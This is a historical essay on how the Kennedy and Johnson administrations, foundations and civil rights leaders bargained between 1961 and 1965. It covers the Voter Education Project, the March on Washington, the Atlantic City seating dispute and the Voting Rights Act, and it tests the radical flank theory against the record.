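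The organisations agreed despite considerable doubts. Urban League board members feared that the campaign would drain money from other programmes, and Wilkins worried that people would think the NAACP had abandoned school integration. SNCC argued for three days in August over whether to choose direct action or voter registration, then set up a separate wing for each. But the League was deeply in debt and struggling to meet its payroll, CORE and SNCC had small budgets, and the SCLC relied on what it could raise in Black churches. Abrahamson presents the promise of foundation money as a large part of why they all joined.

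Tax law delayed the project for months. The foundations wanted to give only to tax-exempt organizations, and most of the civil rights groups did not qualify. The Southern Regional Council did, but it would not take the money without an assurance that it could keep its exemption. The Internal Revenue Service allowed tax-exempt organizations to educate people but could penalize them for political work, and many people considered registering Black voters in Alabama political.

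To secure a tax exemption, Taconic's tax lawyer, Adrian DeWind, described the campaign as research in a letter to Burke Marshall in December 1961. He wrote that the council would study ways of encouraging people to register and would remain nonpartisan. The revenue service approved the exemption in March 1962 after "some nudging" from Robert Kennedy, as the historian Evan Faulkenbury writes in Process History's *Voter Education Project*. Leslie Dunbar, the council's director, later called DeWind's argument that the VEP would research the best way to register voters by registering them "an ingenious kind of theory".

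The exemption is the clearest favour officials did for the movement in 1961 and 1962, but it hardly counts as a concession, since the administration wanted the project at least as much as the organizations did.

### What the money bought

According to Process History, the Voter Education Project (VEP) spent $855,836.59 on 129 registration projects in eleven southern states between March 1962 and October 1964. SNCC Digital Gateway's *Voter Education Project launches* puts the initial grant from the Taconic, Field and Stern foundations at $870,000, almost the same sum. Dobson's figure of about $1 million is based on Dunbar's memory of the yearly income. Taconic gave the most, $250,000 over two years plus $61,590 a year for staff.

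Some of the grants went outside the five national organizations because Dunbar insisted on funding local groups that he thought could register more people. In Mississippi the VEP funded a new body, the Council of Federated Organizations (COFO), through which local members of the NAACP, SNCC and CORE worked together. The NAACP's national office had opposed registration work in the state, and its Mississippi members used COFO to get around that veto.

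SNCC's first grant for Mississippi, in May 1962, was $5,750. The VEP later raised it to $6,375, which also covered work in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The grant was less than one percent of what the VEP eventually spent, but SNCC was so poor that VEP money made up a quarter of its 1962 budget, according to Dobson, citing the historian Taylor Branch. Field workers often had $30 a month for all their personal and office expenses in a county.

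SNCC accepted money from the Voter Education Project only partly because it needed it. James Forman, its executive secretary, thought the project was a "tax dodge" that let foundations friendly to the Democrats register Democratic voters. He took the money because SNCC could use it to expose the denial of the vote in the rural districts where repression was worst, as *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* recounts. The civil rights organizations also knew the South better than Kennedy did. They expected white southerners to attack a registration drive as readily as a sit-in, so they didn't think they were giving up much by accepting his terms. McDew stood with Wilkins, Young, Farmer and King when they announced the project, according to Facing South's *Planting Seeds* (1984).

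The terms mostly concerned accounts and results. Each group had to justify its spending, count the people who tried to register and report any violence. The VEP stopped paying the SCLC for a time until it kept better records. After three months in Mississippi, SNCC reported 41 new voters. The VEP's own tables put the difficulty plainly:

| State | New registrations, April 1962 to December 1963 |
|---|---|
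| Texas | 120,590 |
| Georgia | 46,347 |
| Florida | 37,111 |
| Alabama | 13,487 |
| Louisiana | 5,899 |
| Mississippi | 3,228 |
| All eleven states | 327,588 |

These figures come from the Voter Education Project's *Results of VEP Programs* (1964), and the Texas number includes a suspiciously round 100,000 for the last nine months. Late in 1963 the VEP stopped funding COFO because COFO had registered so few people. The rule of rewarding results moved money away from the places where SNCC had chosen to work, whether or not any donor disapproved of SNCC.

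The VEP failed to end direct action, though. John Lewis of SNCC said there was "no separation" between direct action and registration in practice. A CORE report from Louisiana described local activists moving beyond a "VEP outlook" and seeing the need for nonviolent action against the registrar. With the administration's help, the VEP also paid for SNCC's work in Selma, Alabama, in 1962 and 1963, and New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Voter Education Project* traces the Selma protests of 1965 directly to it.

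Registration workers had some reason to expect federal protection, because Robert Kennedy had told them that he had more power to protect voting than lunch counter protests. He was referring to his legal authority, but suing a sheriff would not stop a beating. In Mississippi, white attackers beat dozens of activists and killed some of them, including Medgar Evers, who had worked with SNCC on registration, and three CORE workers in 1964. Moses sent the Justice Department careful records of the violence. Whatever the department did with them, it did not make registration in Mississippi safe, which was the part of the bargain that mattered most to those at risk.

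The VEP only partly fits the theory of a radical flank effect. The activists who alarmed Kennedy in 1961 were the nonviolent riders of CORE and SNCC, and he offered them money to try to change what they did, which is different from rewarding their rivals. The Urban League is a better example of a moderate group that gained. It had no part in the rides, yet it received a share of a fund that the administration had promoted because of the rides.

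Confrontation also frightened donors away. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and the Carnegie Corporation had long funded work on race relations, and the Southern Regional Council had asked such foundations for support for years. Abrahamson finds that these foundations backed away after the 1954 school desegregation ruling, the Montgomery bus boycott and the Little Rock school integration crisis. The Voter Education Project was funded by small family foundations that were already sympathetic, so it is hard to say that fear of the Freedom Riders persuaded philanthropists in general to act.

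### The breakfast at the Carlyle

Black nationalism does appear as a reason for helping moderates in one private document from early 1963, but a donor's employee wrote it. On 17 January, Jane Lee Eddy, Taconic's executive director, suggested to Currier that he bring the civil rights leaders together regularly to study the problems of Black Americans and win more support from foundations. She worried about "increasingly open hostility to white people", which she blamed on the Black Muslims. She thought this hostility would lead liberal organizations to retreat from civil rights to avoid being associated with radicals.

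Eddy named a group and described a danger before Currier acted, which is better evidence than most of what survives from the White House. But she wanted to prevent a negative flank effect, in which she expected the nationalists to drive away the moderates' friends. Dobson believes that Malcolm X "almost certainly" helped the movement by making it look reasonable to whites, but he offers no evidence from a donor who reacted that way, and Eddy feared the opposite.

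Currier asked Whitney Young to help recruit the other leaders, and they first met on 18 February and kept meeting through the spring. After Evers's murder in June, Currier and Eddy feared an explosion in the South and a worse quarrel between the NAACP and the SCLC, which were already competing for members and money. Currier proposed a breakfast at which all the leaders would appeal to rich donors together.

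Ninety-six business and civic leaders came to the Carlyle Hotel in New York on 19 June, where the heads of the organizations spoke in turn. Jack Greenberg of the Legal Defense Fund recalled that the audience had been "largely oblivious to the problem" and that he could not have reached such people without Currier. Moderate leaders gained access to donors from the meeting, more than access to the president.

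The guests pledged more than $800,000, according to Abrahamson, who notes that another historian puts the pledges at the breakfast at $500,000. Dobson gives $565,000, the same sum that the *New York Times* reported on 18 July as already allocated. Much of the gap between Abrahamson's figure and Dobson's is probably the difference between money pledged and money allocated. For comparison, the NAACP's national budget that year was $1.2 million.

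Currier and the leaders created two bodies to handle the gifts. The Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which Currier and Young co-chaired, took gifts that were not tax-deductible, and a sister committee took the rest. The King Institute's catalogue entry for Branton's *Memo to Members of Council for United Civil Rights Leadership* (1963) indicates that by August, Wiley Branton, the lawyer who ran the VEP, was writing to the members of both bodies on the council's behalf. The leaders thus dealt with the same small circle in both the VEP and the council.

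The council divided the money according to each organization's existing budget, so the groups with the largest budgets got the most. Lewis said that Wilkins was mainly responsible for this formula. In Lewis's account, SNCC received $15,000 and every other group at least $100,000. He may have slightly overstated the other groups' shares, because six other organizations had leaders on the council, and $100,000 for each would have come to more than the $565,000 allocated by July. SNCC's share was less than three percent of either total.

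Currier let the leaders set the shares, so the unequal division does not show that donors were rewarding moderation. Wilkins proposed a rule that favored the NAACP. Differences in the organizations' age and size would have produced much the same division even if no one had cared about tactics. Lewis said SNCC was "considered the kids, the upstarts", and being new may have reduced its share as much as being militant did. He also said the money came without the conditions SNCC had feared.

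### The March on Washington

On 18 June, the day before the breakfast, representatives of the SCLC, CORE and SNCC met in A. Philip Randolph's New York office for what Abrahamson describes as their first discussion of a march on Washington. Mahoney's *March Committee on Jobs* (1963), a report for SNCC on that week's planning, covers internal conflicts, according to the catalogue of the King papers. The organizers were evidently disagreeing before the president had spoken to them about a march.

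Kennedy sent his civil rights bill to Congress on 19 June and asked for calm while it was under debate, saying that "unruly tactics or pressures will not help". The leaders all refused. Farmer said that legislators needed the pressure of peaceful demonstrations, Wilkins defended protest as an American tradition, and King warned of a mass protest in Washington if southern members tried to block the bill. Kennedy could not rely even on Wilkins, the moderate head of the NAACP, to separate himself from the demonstrators. Abrahamson places this exchange at the White House meeting of 22 June, but the newspaper report he cites appeared on 20 June, so Kennedy knew the leaders' answer before he met them.

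At the White House on 22 June, the day King was privately warned about his advisers, Kennedy asked again, and Randolph replied that people were already in the street. Currier spoke in favour of the march, and leaned across to tell the president that the movement needed private money as well as the government's. Leslie Dunbar, sitting beside Currier, remembered "just two rich men confronting each other".

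By mid-July Kennedy had changed his position. He told a news conference that the march would be "a peaceful assembly calling for a redress of grievances". He had failed to stop the march, and by praising it as peaceful he gave the organizers a reason to keep it that way.

On 28 August the marchers held an orderly rally, without the disruption at the Capitol that some people had talked about earlier in the year. The June exchanges do not show who dropped civil disobedience or when. Kennedy wanted it dropped, and the organizers who were lobbying for his bill quite possibly did too. The NAACP was the movement's main lobbyist in Washington that year, and it would have had to explain any sit-in at the Capitol to the members of Congress whose votes it was seeking.

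There is better evidence of control over what people said. The other organizers, who were Lewis's allies, made him rewrite his speech because they thought the draft would offend the administration. SNCC kept its place on the platform on condition that Lewis, its chairman, soften his criticism of the president. James Baldwin, who had brought the angry guests to Robert Kennedy's meeting in May, did not speak, and the theologian James Cone later wrote that the organizers feared what Baldwin might say.

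### Malcolm X's charge

On 10 November 1963 Malcolm X gave his version of these events in a Detroit speech called "Message to the Grass Roots". He said angry Black people had planned to descend on the White House and the Capitol and to disrupt traffic on the streets and at the airport. In his account, Kennedy told the recognized leaders to stop them, and the leaders answered that they could not stop what they had not started. Currier then called the leaders to a New York hotel, set up the council and gave them money and publicity so that they could take over the march. Malcolm X said the leaders then told people which signs to carry, which songs to sing and when to leave town, and that this turned a revolt into "a circus".

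Parts of Malcolm X's account closely match the record. Kennedy asked the leaders to call off the march, and Randolph refused in much the terms Malcolm X described. A rich white donor helped lead the council and attended the meeting with the president, and the organizers censored a speech. Abrahamson, writing for Currier's foundation, says that Malcolm X relied on press reports and rumour and got key facts wrong, but grants that his listeners found the story essentially true. Cone, who had no such tie to the donors, thought Malcolm X's language was harsh but his account was correct.

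The order of events counts against Malcolm's central claim, that the leaders' refusal at the White House meeting set the plan in motion. Currier had been gathering the leaders since February and proposed the breakfast after Evers's death. The guests made their pledges on 19 June, three days before the White House meeting. The leaders also had a better claim to the march than Malcolm allowed, since Randolph was hosting its planners, with the SCLC, CORE and SNCC represented, before any money had changed hands. Currier also argued for the march directly to Kennedy, which he would have been unlikely to do if the president had engaged him to defuse it.

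These dates still allow a weaker form of the charge, that donors influenced the leaders without giving them instructions. The council was handing out money by mid-July, while the organizers were still deciding what kind of march to hold, and leaders who had just met ninety-six wealthy donors had something to lose from a riot in Washington. One test would be to look for an organizer who wanted civil disobedience in June and dropped it in July with the donors in mind.

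Among the organizers, Lewis and Forman give the most useful reply, because SNCC had received the least money and had little reason to flatter Currier. Lewis wrote that SNCC would always have chosen its independence over money, and that nobody had asked it to choose. Forman said that Currier had probably done the most to hold the council together, "because he represented a source of funds", but he also thought it was right for a white man who was not a movement leader to leave eventually.

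Currier resigned in September 1964. SNCC and CORE had gone ahead with Freedom Summer in Mississippi, and their quarrels with the other members had grown worse. He was frustrated that he could not shape the council's main decisions, which suggests that he had not captured the movement in 1963. The council raised about $1.6 million in all and broke up in 1966, after donations had begun to decline.

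## What Johnson granted and refused, 1963 to 1965

Kennedy died twelve days after Malcolm X's Detroit speech, with his civil rights bill still in the House of Representatives. Johnson took over the bill and signed it in July 1964, then signed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. Between the two laws, he refused Mississippi's Black Democrats the seats they wanted at his party's convention. He recorded many of his telephone calls in these years, so we can compare what he and the moderate leaders asked of each other.

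### Johnson on the telephone

Johnson started calling civil rights leaders before Kennedy's funeral. On 24 November 1963 he asked Whitney Young how he should consult them about passing the civil rights and tax bills, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's catalogue entry for *Telephone conversation # 38* (1963). He called King the next day. *Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King, Jr. on 25 November 1963*, an edited transcript from the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, describes that call as part of a "methodical cultivation" of all the major civil rights leaders. Johnson thanked King for his public support, complained that the civil rights bill had not even passed the House, and said he would need the leaders' help. King promised it. Neither man mentioned demonstrations or militants in the recorded part of the call.

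Johnson was more explicit about his terms on 6 January 1964. In the same edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Whitney Young on 6 January 1964* (2022), he told Young that he felt obliged to do something Kennedy had wanted. The Miller Center's *Conversation with WHITNEY YOUNG, January 6, 1964* lists the appointment of judges first among the topics, so he probably meant appointing Black judges. He said he would not do it unless "the whole Negro community knows that I'm doing it", and knows that the Democrats are doing it. In return for the favour, he wanted credit with Black voters, ten months before an election. He was also annoyed with the Black magazine *Jet*, which he thought was accusing him of hating Black people. Young told him not to worry, and agreed when Johnson said "you be my ambassador".

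On the same day, Johnson asked Wilkins for advice on his planned poverty programme and discussed how to end debate on the civil rights bill in the Senate. Wilkins recommended two candidates for judgeships, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 1200* (1964). Later that month, Johnson invited King, Wilkins, Young and Farmer to the White House with one night's notice and talked with them for 90 minutes, according to Real Time 1960s' *LBJ Meets with MLK and Other Civil Rights Leaders*. That list includes nobody from SNCC, which had sent representatives to Kennedy's White House the summer before. In a call to King a year later, Johnson named the leaders he met with and again left out SNCC. He may have been narrowing his circle to the more moderate organizations, but he gave no reason, and SNCC was also much smaller and younger than the others.

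Wilkins talked to Johnson by telephone more than any other Black leader did, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Roy Wilkins on 6 February 1964*. In that call, Johnson wanted help with a government film about the March on Washington, meant for foreign audiences. Southern politicians had complained about the film, and Robert Kennedy disliked it too. Johnson thought it was "just people shoving and marching" and wanted to add presidents explaining the right of petition, but he feared that King might denounce him for tampering. Wilkins told him to say that the attorney general had recommended the changes, since nobody could question Kennedy's credentials on civil rights. Wilkins also reported on his lobbying of the House Republican leader. Johnson ended by asking Wilkins to spend some nights working out how to get the civil rights bill past the Senate.

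This is a very small flank effect, because the prospect of criticism from King made Wilkins more useful to Johnson. But Wilkins would have had access to Johnson anyway, since the two men had been bargaining long before Birmingham. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Roy Wilkins -- Interview I* (1969), Wilkins recalls arguing with Johnson, when Johnson was in the Senate, over the rule that let southerners filibuster bills, and he still gives him credit for the Civil Rights Act of 1957.

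While the civil rights bill was pending, Johnson asked movement leaders to halt demonstrations, arguing that protests angered whites and lost votes in Congress. SNCC, CORE and the SCLC all refused, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, a website run by veterans of the movement. King rejected the request at a rally of more than 4,000 people in Atlanta. He was willing to lobby for the bill and praise the president, but he thought protest had put civil rights on the national agenda and that the bill would not pass without more of it.

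### What Congress added to the bill

Kennedy's bill of June 1963 already contained weak versions of two provisions that later became central to the Act. One created a commission on employment that covered only the government and its contractors, and let the president decide its powers. The other allowed but did not require the government to refuse money to programmes that discriminated. Downing's legislative history for Congress, *The Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1965), traces how both became stronger.

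The ban on discrimination by private employers came from the House. On 22 July 1963 its Committee on Education and Labor approved a separate fair employment bill covering employers with 25 or more workers. Kennedy had endorsed such legislation in his message of 19 June, but his advisers thought it would endanger his own bill, and he had left it out. A House Judiciary subcommittee added it, and on 2 October sent the full committee a much broader bill than the administration had wanted.

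Robert Kennedy himself proposed the power to cut off federal money, in testimony to a Senate committee on 23 August. He suggested that agencies be required to end discrimination in the programmes they paid for, and that anyone who lost money as a result be able to go to court. The House subcommittee adopted both changes. The administration made this addition two months after the June bill and five days before the March on Washington. The march may have encouraged it, but Downing gives no motive.

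The subcommittee also let the attorney general sue to protect any constitutional right. Robert Kennedy had argued against this proposal, known as Title III, in May, and on 15 October he told the committee that it would give his office too much discretion. *Delivering on a Dream*, a history of the House's part in the Act, says that civil rights groups had long wanted the subcommittee's additions. The additions angered William McCulloch, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, who thought the Democrats had swapped a moderate bill for an extreme one. The full committee's compromise of 20 November kept the ban on job discrimination but took away the new commission's power to issue orders, and it reduced Title III to a right to join cases that others had started. The attorney general could also sue to integrate public facilities.

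Howard Smith of Virginia, a segregationist, added sex to the kinds of job discrimination the bill would forbid. Critics accused him of trying to kill the bill, but he said he was supporting the National Woman's Party. Representative Martha Griffiths of Michigan led the effort to keep the word in the bill, according to DocsTeach, an educational website that reproduces documents from the period. In the Senate, the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, negotiated a substitute with the bill's managers and the Justice Department. The substitute gave state and local agencies the first chance to settle many complaints.

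| Subject | Kennedy's bill, June 1963 | Act of July 1964 | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Commission for government and its contractors | Ban on discrimination by private employers, unions and employment agencies; commission without power to issue orders | House committees; the Senate added exceptions |
| Federal money | Government may withhold it | Agencies must end discrimination and may cut off money, one programme at a time | Robert Kennedy and the House subcommittee; the Senate narrowed the cut-off |
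| Parks, libraries and similar facilities | Nothing | Attorney general may sue | House subcommittee and full committee |
| Hotels and restaurants | Ban; attorney general may sue in individual cases | Ban; attorney general may sue where there is a pattern of discrimination | Dirksen and the Senate leaders |
| Sex discrimination at work | Nothing | Ban | Smith, with Griffiths |

Johnson kept lobbying for the bill and asked the leaders to do the same, but most of the new language came from members of Congress, so little of it can have resulted from a president's private fear of militants. Several parts of the law had also been proposed before the Birmingham marches, which began in April 1963 and made a strong law likely to pass. On 31 January House Republicans, including McCulloch, had proposed creating an employment commission with power over federal contractors and letting the attorney general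 sue to integrate schools. On 28 March Republican senators had proposed banning discrimination by hotels and by employers with 50 or more workers.

On 2 July 1964, Johnson asked Wilkins when to sign the Civil Rights Act. Wilkins advised him to sign promptly, so that Republicans could attend the ceremony before going to their convention (*Lyndon B. Johnson and Roy O. Wilkins on 2 July 1964*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, 2024). Johnson signed it that evening.

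### Harlem and the pause in demonstrations

Two weeks later a white police officer in New York shot and killed James Powell, who was fifteen. Fighting between young Black residents and the police grew into a riot in Harlem, and riots followed in other northeastern cities. On 20 July Johnson told his press secretary, George Reedy, that he was concerned about how riots and demonstrations would affect the vote in the South, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 4286* (1964). The next day Robert Kennedy warned him against fighting the election over civil rights, according to an extract that KC Johnson transcribed. Both men feared that white Democrats would vote for the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, who had opposed the Civil Rights Act.

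That evening Johnson publicly condemned the riots and called for law and order. He compared them with recent killings by the Ku Klux Klan, saying that Americans had a right to safety in Georgia, Mississippi or New York City. Germany, in *Lyndon B. Johnson and Civil Rights*, an introduction to the recordings of July to November 1964, adds that Johnson suspected Communists or rich Texan conservatives of being behind some of the disorder. On 24 July he met Goldwater privately, and the White House announced that both candidates would avoid raising racial tensions. Johnson plainly saw a threat, but he responded by reassuring white voters, and Germany describes no offer of new civil rights measures to calm the cities.

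The moderates responded to the same election. On 28 July Wilkins told Johnson of a coming meeting to call off demonstrations and concentrate on voting, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 4361* (1964). The entry does not show whether Johnson had asked for this. The leaders met in New York on 29 July and called for a "broad curtailment, if not total moratorium" on mass marches, picketing and demonstrations until election day, 3 November. Their statement, which The Voice's *Leaders Explain Strategy Switch on Rights Front* (1964) printed in full, argued that Goldwater's candidacy threatened the enforcement of the new Act and that the movement should put its energy into registering voters. Wilkins told reporters that the statement was not a pro-Johnson document, but it gave Johnson what he had failed to get during the winter.

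A second statement dealt with the riots. The leaders opposed looting and vandalism but distinguished them sharply from legitimate protest. In return, they asked for help on jobs, housing and schools, saying that "Responsible Negro leadership needs desperately responsive white leadership". This comes close to stating the flank argument as a bargaining position. If officials wanted moderates to be able to calm the cities, they would have to give them results they could point to.

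The Voice credited both statements to the leaders of six organizations, and its photograph includes John Lewis and James Farmer. But *SNCC and CORE Reject Protest Moratorium at New York Strategy Meeting* (1964), in SNCC's newspaper, The Student Voice, reported that Lewis and Farmer had declined to endorse the pause. They thought conditions in places like the Mississippi Delta required continuous nonviolent action. SNCC and CORE issued their own statement arguing that demonstrations had been crucial to progress, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Rights Groups Split on Suspending Protests Because of Riots*.

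CORE rejected the pause but did not excuse the riots. CORE (1964) wrote in its newspaper that "the rioters were wrong, however great their grievances", while admitting that civil rights groups, including CORE, had failed to remove the causes. Farmer had been one of the four men in the White House that January, but in July he sided with SNCC against Wilkins, Young and King over a tactic that all of them had used or defended a year earlier. King's change is more surprising because he had refused a similar request from Johnson while the bill was pending. By July the bill was law, and Goldwater's candidacy had given King a reason to protect it.

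### Two seats at Atlantic City

Almost two-thirds of Johnson's recorded conversations on race in the summer and autumn of 1964 were about Mississippi, where Klansmen abducted and murdered three civil rights workers on 21 June. Johnson responded with a federal presence that activists had wanted for years. By July the FBI reportedly had 153 agents on the case, and on 10 July it opened a field office in the state, which had been without one since 1946. White violence against nonviolent workers, two of them white northerners, produced this concession before the Harlem riot began.

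The same activists soon made a request that was politically riskier for Johnson. In April they had founded the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party because the state's regular Democratic Party was all white. In a mock election the previous November, more than 83,000 Black Mississippians had cast ballots to show that they would vote if allowed. The new party chose delegates at local meetings and a state convention, and in August it sent 68 of them to the Democratic National Convention in Atlantic City, New Jersey, to ask for the regulars' seats. By the standards set out earlier they were hardly militants, since they used the party's own procedures and supported Johnson for president, while the regulars would not promise to support him.

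The Freedom Democrats had a realistic plan to force a floor vote. The convention's Credentials Committee had 110 members, and eleven could send a minority report to the floor. If eight state delegations then asked for a roll call, the whole convention would have to vote. One historian estimates that 37 committee members sympathized with the Freedom Democrats in mid-August.

Johnson had more than seventy telephone calls about seating the Freedom Democrats. He believed that seating them would drive white southerners out of the party and lose him white votes elsewhere. When he told Governor Carl Sanders of Georgia that he would seat every one of the regular delegates, he added that "they oughtn't to be", because they would not let a single Black man into a precinct meeting, according to the transcript on KC Johnson's website. SNAC's catalogue entry *LBJ Recording of Telephone Conversation, WH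 Series, ROY WILKINS, 9:50A* lists the NAACP's position on the Freedom Democrats as a topic of his call with Wilkins, but does not include what either man said.

On 22 August Fannie Lou Hamer, a former sharecropper, told the committee and a television audience that she had lost her job and been savagely beaten in jail for trying to register voters. If the party was not seated, she said, "I question America". The next day Congressman Al Ullman of Oregon proposed giving the Freedom Democrats two seats, and Johnson's people built their offer around this idea. Senator Hubert Humphrey led the negotiations, and Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, flew in to pressure the Freedom Democrats' lawyer, Joseph Rauh. By 25 August the Freedom Democrats could not find even eleven supporters on the committee.

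The plan the convention passed that evening had four parts. The regulars would have to sign a loyalty oath. Two Freedom Democrats, Aaron Henry and Ed King, would sit as delegates at large, attached to no state. The rest of the Freedom Democrats would be guests, and a commission would write rules against racial exclusion for the 1968 convention. Because the plan promised reform as well as two seats, moderates could reasonably call it a gain.

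The Freedom Democrats voted down Johnson's offer twice. They had been willing to split Mississippi's seats with any regulars loyal to Johnson, but the offer gave them none of those seats. The White House also chose their delegates for them, naming Henry, the president of the state NAACP, and Ed King, a white minister, and it had kept Hamer, the party's best-known speaker, at a distance. Johnson wanted moderate partners who could accept terms for the movement, but the Freedom Democrats had organized themselves to decide as a group, so no leader could accept for them.

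Johnson felt he had escaped a disaster. On 5 September Reuther told him that if the challenge had succeeded, northern voters would have said that "the Freedom Riders have captured the Democratic Party". Reuther had helped organize the March on Washington and had raised money for civil rights groups. The problem for SNCC workers was that men like Reuther had been their friends. King, Wilkins, Farmer and the march's organizer, Bayard Rustin, had also attended the convention as advisers, but their standing with the president had not won the challengers a better offer.

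A history of SNCC in the magazine New Politics says that many of its workers came away convinced that conventional politics, like King's religious nonviolence, led nowhere, or to gains so small that they amounted to trickery. Moderates had mainly argued to younger activists that lobbying and access would produce results, and the activists had now tested that argument with a loyal party, a lawful procedure and a witness heard nationwide. Not all SNCC workers were disillusioned. Some left in November 1965 to work with the Freedom Democrats, who were still trying to change the Democratic Party from inside.

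At Atlantic City, Johnson, who had just signed the Civil Rights Act, refused people who had worked through the rules. His refusal pushed activists away from the moderates and helped produce the militancy that moderates were supposed to prevent. This differs from the usual account of the flank effect, in which militancy leads to concessions.

### Selma and the Voting Rights Act

After winning the November election, Johnson turned to voting rights. On 15 January 1965 he returned a call from King, and their whole conversation is in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon B. Johnson and Martin Luther King Jr. on 15 January 1965*. Johnson said he had talked to the attorney general about voter registration and had people "working on it". His own idea was to let anyone who was old enough and could read and write register at the post office, where the postmaster was a federal employee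 he could replace. King agreed that this was important. Johnson had told him about the plan at the White House some days earlier, and King had kept it quiet at his request.

The LBJ Presidential Library's catalogue entry, *Telephone conversation # 6737* (1965), dates the call to 15 January 1965, and Johnson mentions that date during the call. KC Johnson's website puts part of the same conversation on 13 June, after the Selma marches. The LBJ Tapes' *A Right to Vote* places the call almost two months before state troopers attacked the marchers. Work on a voting law had therefore begun before the violence that people usually credit for the law.

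Johnson planned to send Congress the voting bill after his bills on education, health and poverty, which he wanted passed in the first ninety days, before southern senators could hold up everything over civil rights. He asked King to have the NAACP, the Urban League and King's own organization lobby the committees for those bills. He also asked King to find the most absurd case of a Black citizen being refused the vote and to repeat it on radio, on television and in churches until ordinary whites agreed that it was unfair.

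King's main request was for a Black member of the Cabinet, which he said the heads of all the civil rights organizations wanted. Johnson would not promise it, because he thought a public bargain would prevent the creation of a new housing department. He hoped to give that department to Robert Weaver, a Black official who had run the existing housing agency since 1961. The department was created in November 1965, and Weaver took charge in January 1966. The moderates got what they had asked for after a year's wait, from a president who was already half committed to it, and neither King nor Johnson had mentioned a militant alternative.

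That winter the SCLC and SNCC were demonstrating in Selma, Alabama, where officials kept most Black residents off the voter rolls. Malcolm X visited the town in February, a few weeks before his murder. Coretta Scott King later recalled that he told her he wanted to make her husband's work easier, since whites who saw the alternative might be more willing to listen to King. Her recollection is evidence that Malcolm X understood the flank effect and hoped to produce it, but not that he succeeded. Johnson already had people working on a voting law weeks before the visit.

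On 7 March state troopers and a sheriff's posse beat marchers leaving Selma for the state capital, Montgomery. By the middle of the month, troopers and segregationists had killed two civil rights workers in Alabama, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LBJ Voiced Civil Rights Strategy on Tape*. Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law on 15 March. King telegraphed that no president had ever made a more moving plea for human rights, according to *Explore the Archives*, a collection of Johnson's letters on the subject. On 18 March Governor George Wallace telephoned Johnson to complain about the nuns, priests and "bearded beatniks" arriving for the next nonviolent march, which King was to lead.

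Selma hastened the bill and probably made it stronger. Johnson's sketch in January would have kept a simple literacy requirement. The Act he signed on 6 August suspended literacy tests in states and counties that had used them and where fewer than half of adults were registered or voted in 1964. It also let the federal government send examiners to register voters there, and required those places to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Moderates still had to defend the bill in Congress. On 7 July, the day after the House began its debate, King telephoned Johnson and said he feared that a weaker Republican substitute might replace it, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King Jr. on 7 July 1965*.

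### Old demands and new laws

Haines credits radicals with helping moderates win laws during the racial crisis that the NAACP and Urban League had long demanded. According to Morgan's summary, Haines lists the Civil Rights Act, the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 and the Voting Rights Act. Haines concludes that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones.

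He is right that the demands were old. According to Congressional Quarterly's chronology of civil rights bills, in 1947 a Senate subcommittee acted on a fair employment bill and the House voted to ban the poll tax. Since the NAACP had been lobbying all that time, something besides its lobbying must explain why Congress acted in 1964 and 1965. This counts against giving the moderates all the credit, but it does not identify what was new.

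Morgan says Haines had groups like the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers in mind. The Panthers cannot have influenced any of the four laws, because Newton and Seale founded the party fourteen months after Johnson signed the last of them. The Economic Opportunity Act, which launched the War on Poverty, is also a poor example of a response to rioters, since Johnson was asking Wilkins about the programme half a year before the Harlem riot. In January 1965, it was Johnson who urged King to lobby for the education law.

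Johnson did once describe the danger in terms that could support Haines's argument. Near the end of the January call, he told King that if the civil rights bill had stayed stuck in a House committee, there might have been "a lot more revolution in this country than you could handle". King agreed. The remark suggests that Johnson valued the Act partly because it helped King keep control of his side. But Johnson made it six months after signing the Act, while asking King for a favour, and he named no group. It is weaker evidence than Marshall's warning of May 1963, which came before a decision.

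Haines's case is stronger if the militants are CORE, SNCC and the SCLC. Time's *From Satisfaction to Fury* reported that delegates at the NAACP's convention, held just before the Act became law, felt events had vindicated their reliance on courts and legislation, and that Wilkins criticized the "reckless adventurism" of more militant groups. Yet Congress began moving toward such a law only after protesters from those groups had filled the jails. The New Politics history likewise argues that the Voting Rights Act would have been impossible without SNCC. On this reading, Wilkins benefited from groups he criticized. As with Birmingham, though, the protests may simply have moved officials directly.

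A simpler explanation is that nonviolent protesters exposed segregation and provoked white officials into violence on camera, the public reacted, and a Congress with a large Democratic majority passed the laws. This explanation doesn't depend on the contrast between moderates and militants. It fits 1965 well, because the 1964 election had enlarged the majority, Johnson had already decided to seek a voting law, and Selma gave him a reason to hurry. It fits 1964 less well, because southern Democrats opposed the bill and its supporters needed Republican votes to end the filibuster. Any account of that year has to include the bargaining by Dirksen, who attached conditions that neither the marchers nor the moderates had requested.

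Haines has more trouble than his rivals explaining Johnson's refusals. In the summer of 1964 Johnson faced riots, an alarmed white public and moderate leaders who had offered to suspend demonstrations. If fear of militants were enough to make a president reward moderates, Johnson would probably have done so then. But he asked for law and order and offered the Freedom Democrats two seats they did not want. He expected to lose white votes in November if he offered more. By March 1965 he had won the election, the marchers in Selma were nonviolent and the violence on television came from Alabama's police, so he could give the moderates what they wanted at much less risk.

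## Surveillance of the leaders with whom presidents negotiated

Shortly before Johnson received King and three other leaders at the White House in January 1964, an assistant director of the FBI authorized a proposal to promote a new Black leader after the Bureau had brought King down. The FBI was part of the Justice Department, which had helped draft the civil rights bill and was now lobbying for it. The Bureau had been listening to King's telephone calls since the previous autumn and was trying to ruin him while another part of the government was asking for his help.

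Most of the evidence comes from two congressional investigations of the 1970s. The Senate's Church Committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, published its conclusions in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). A House committee examined King's assassination, and its findings appear on the US National Archives page *Findings on MLK Assassination*. Both committees read FBI files and took testimony from the people who had written them.

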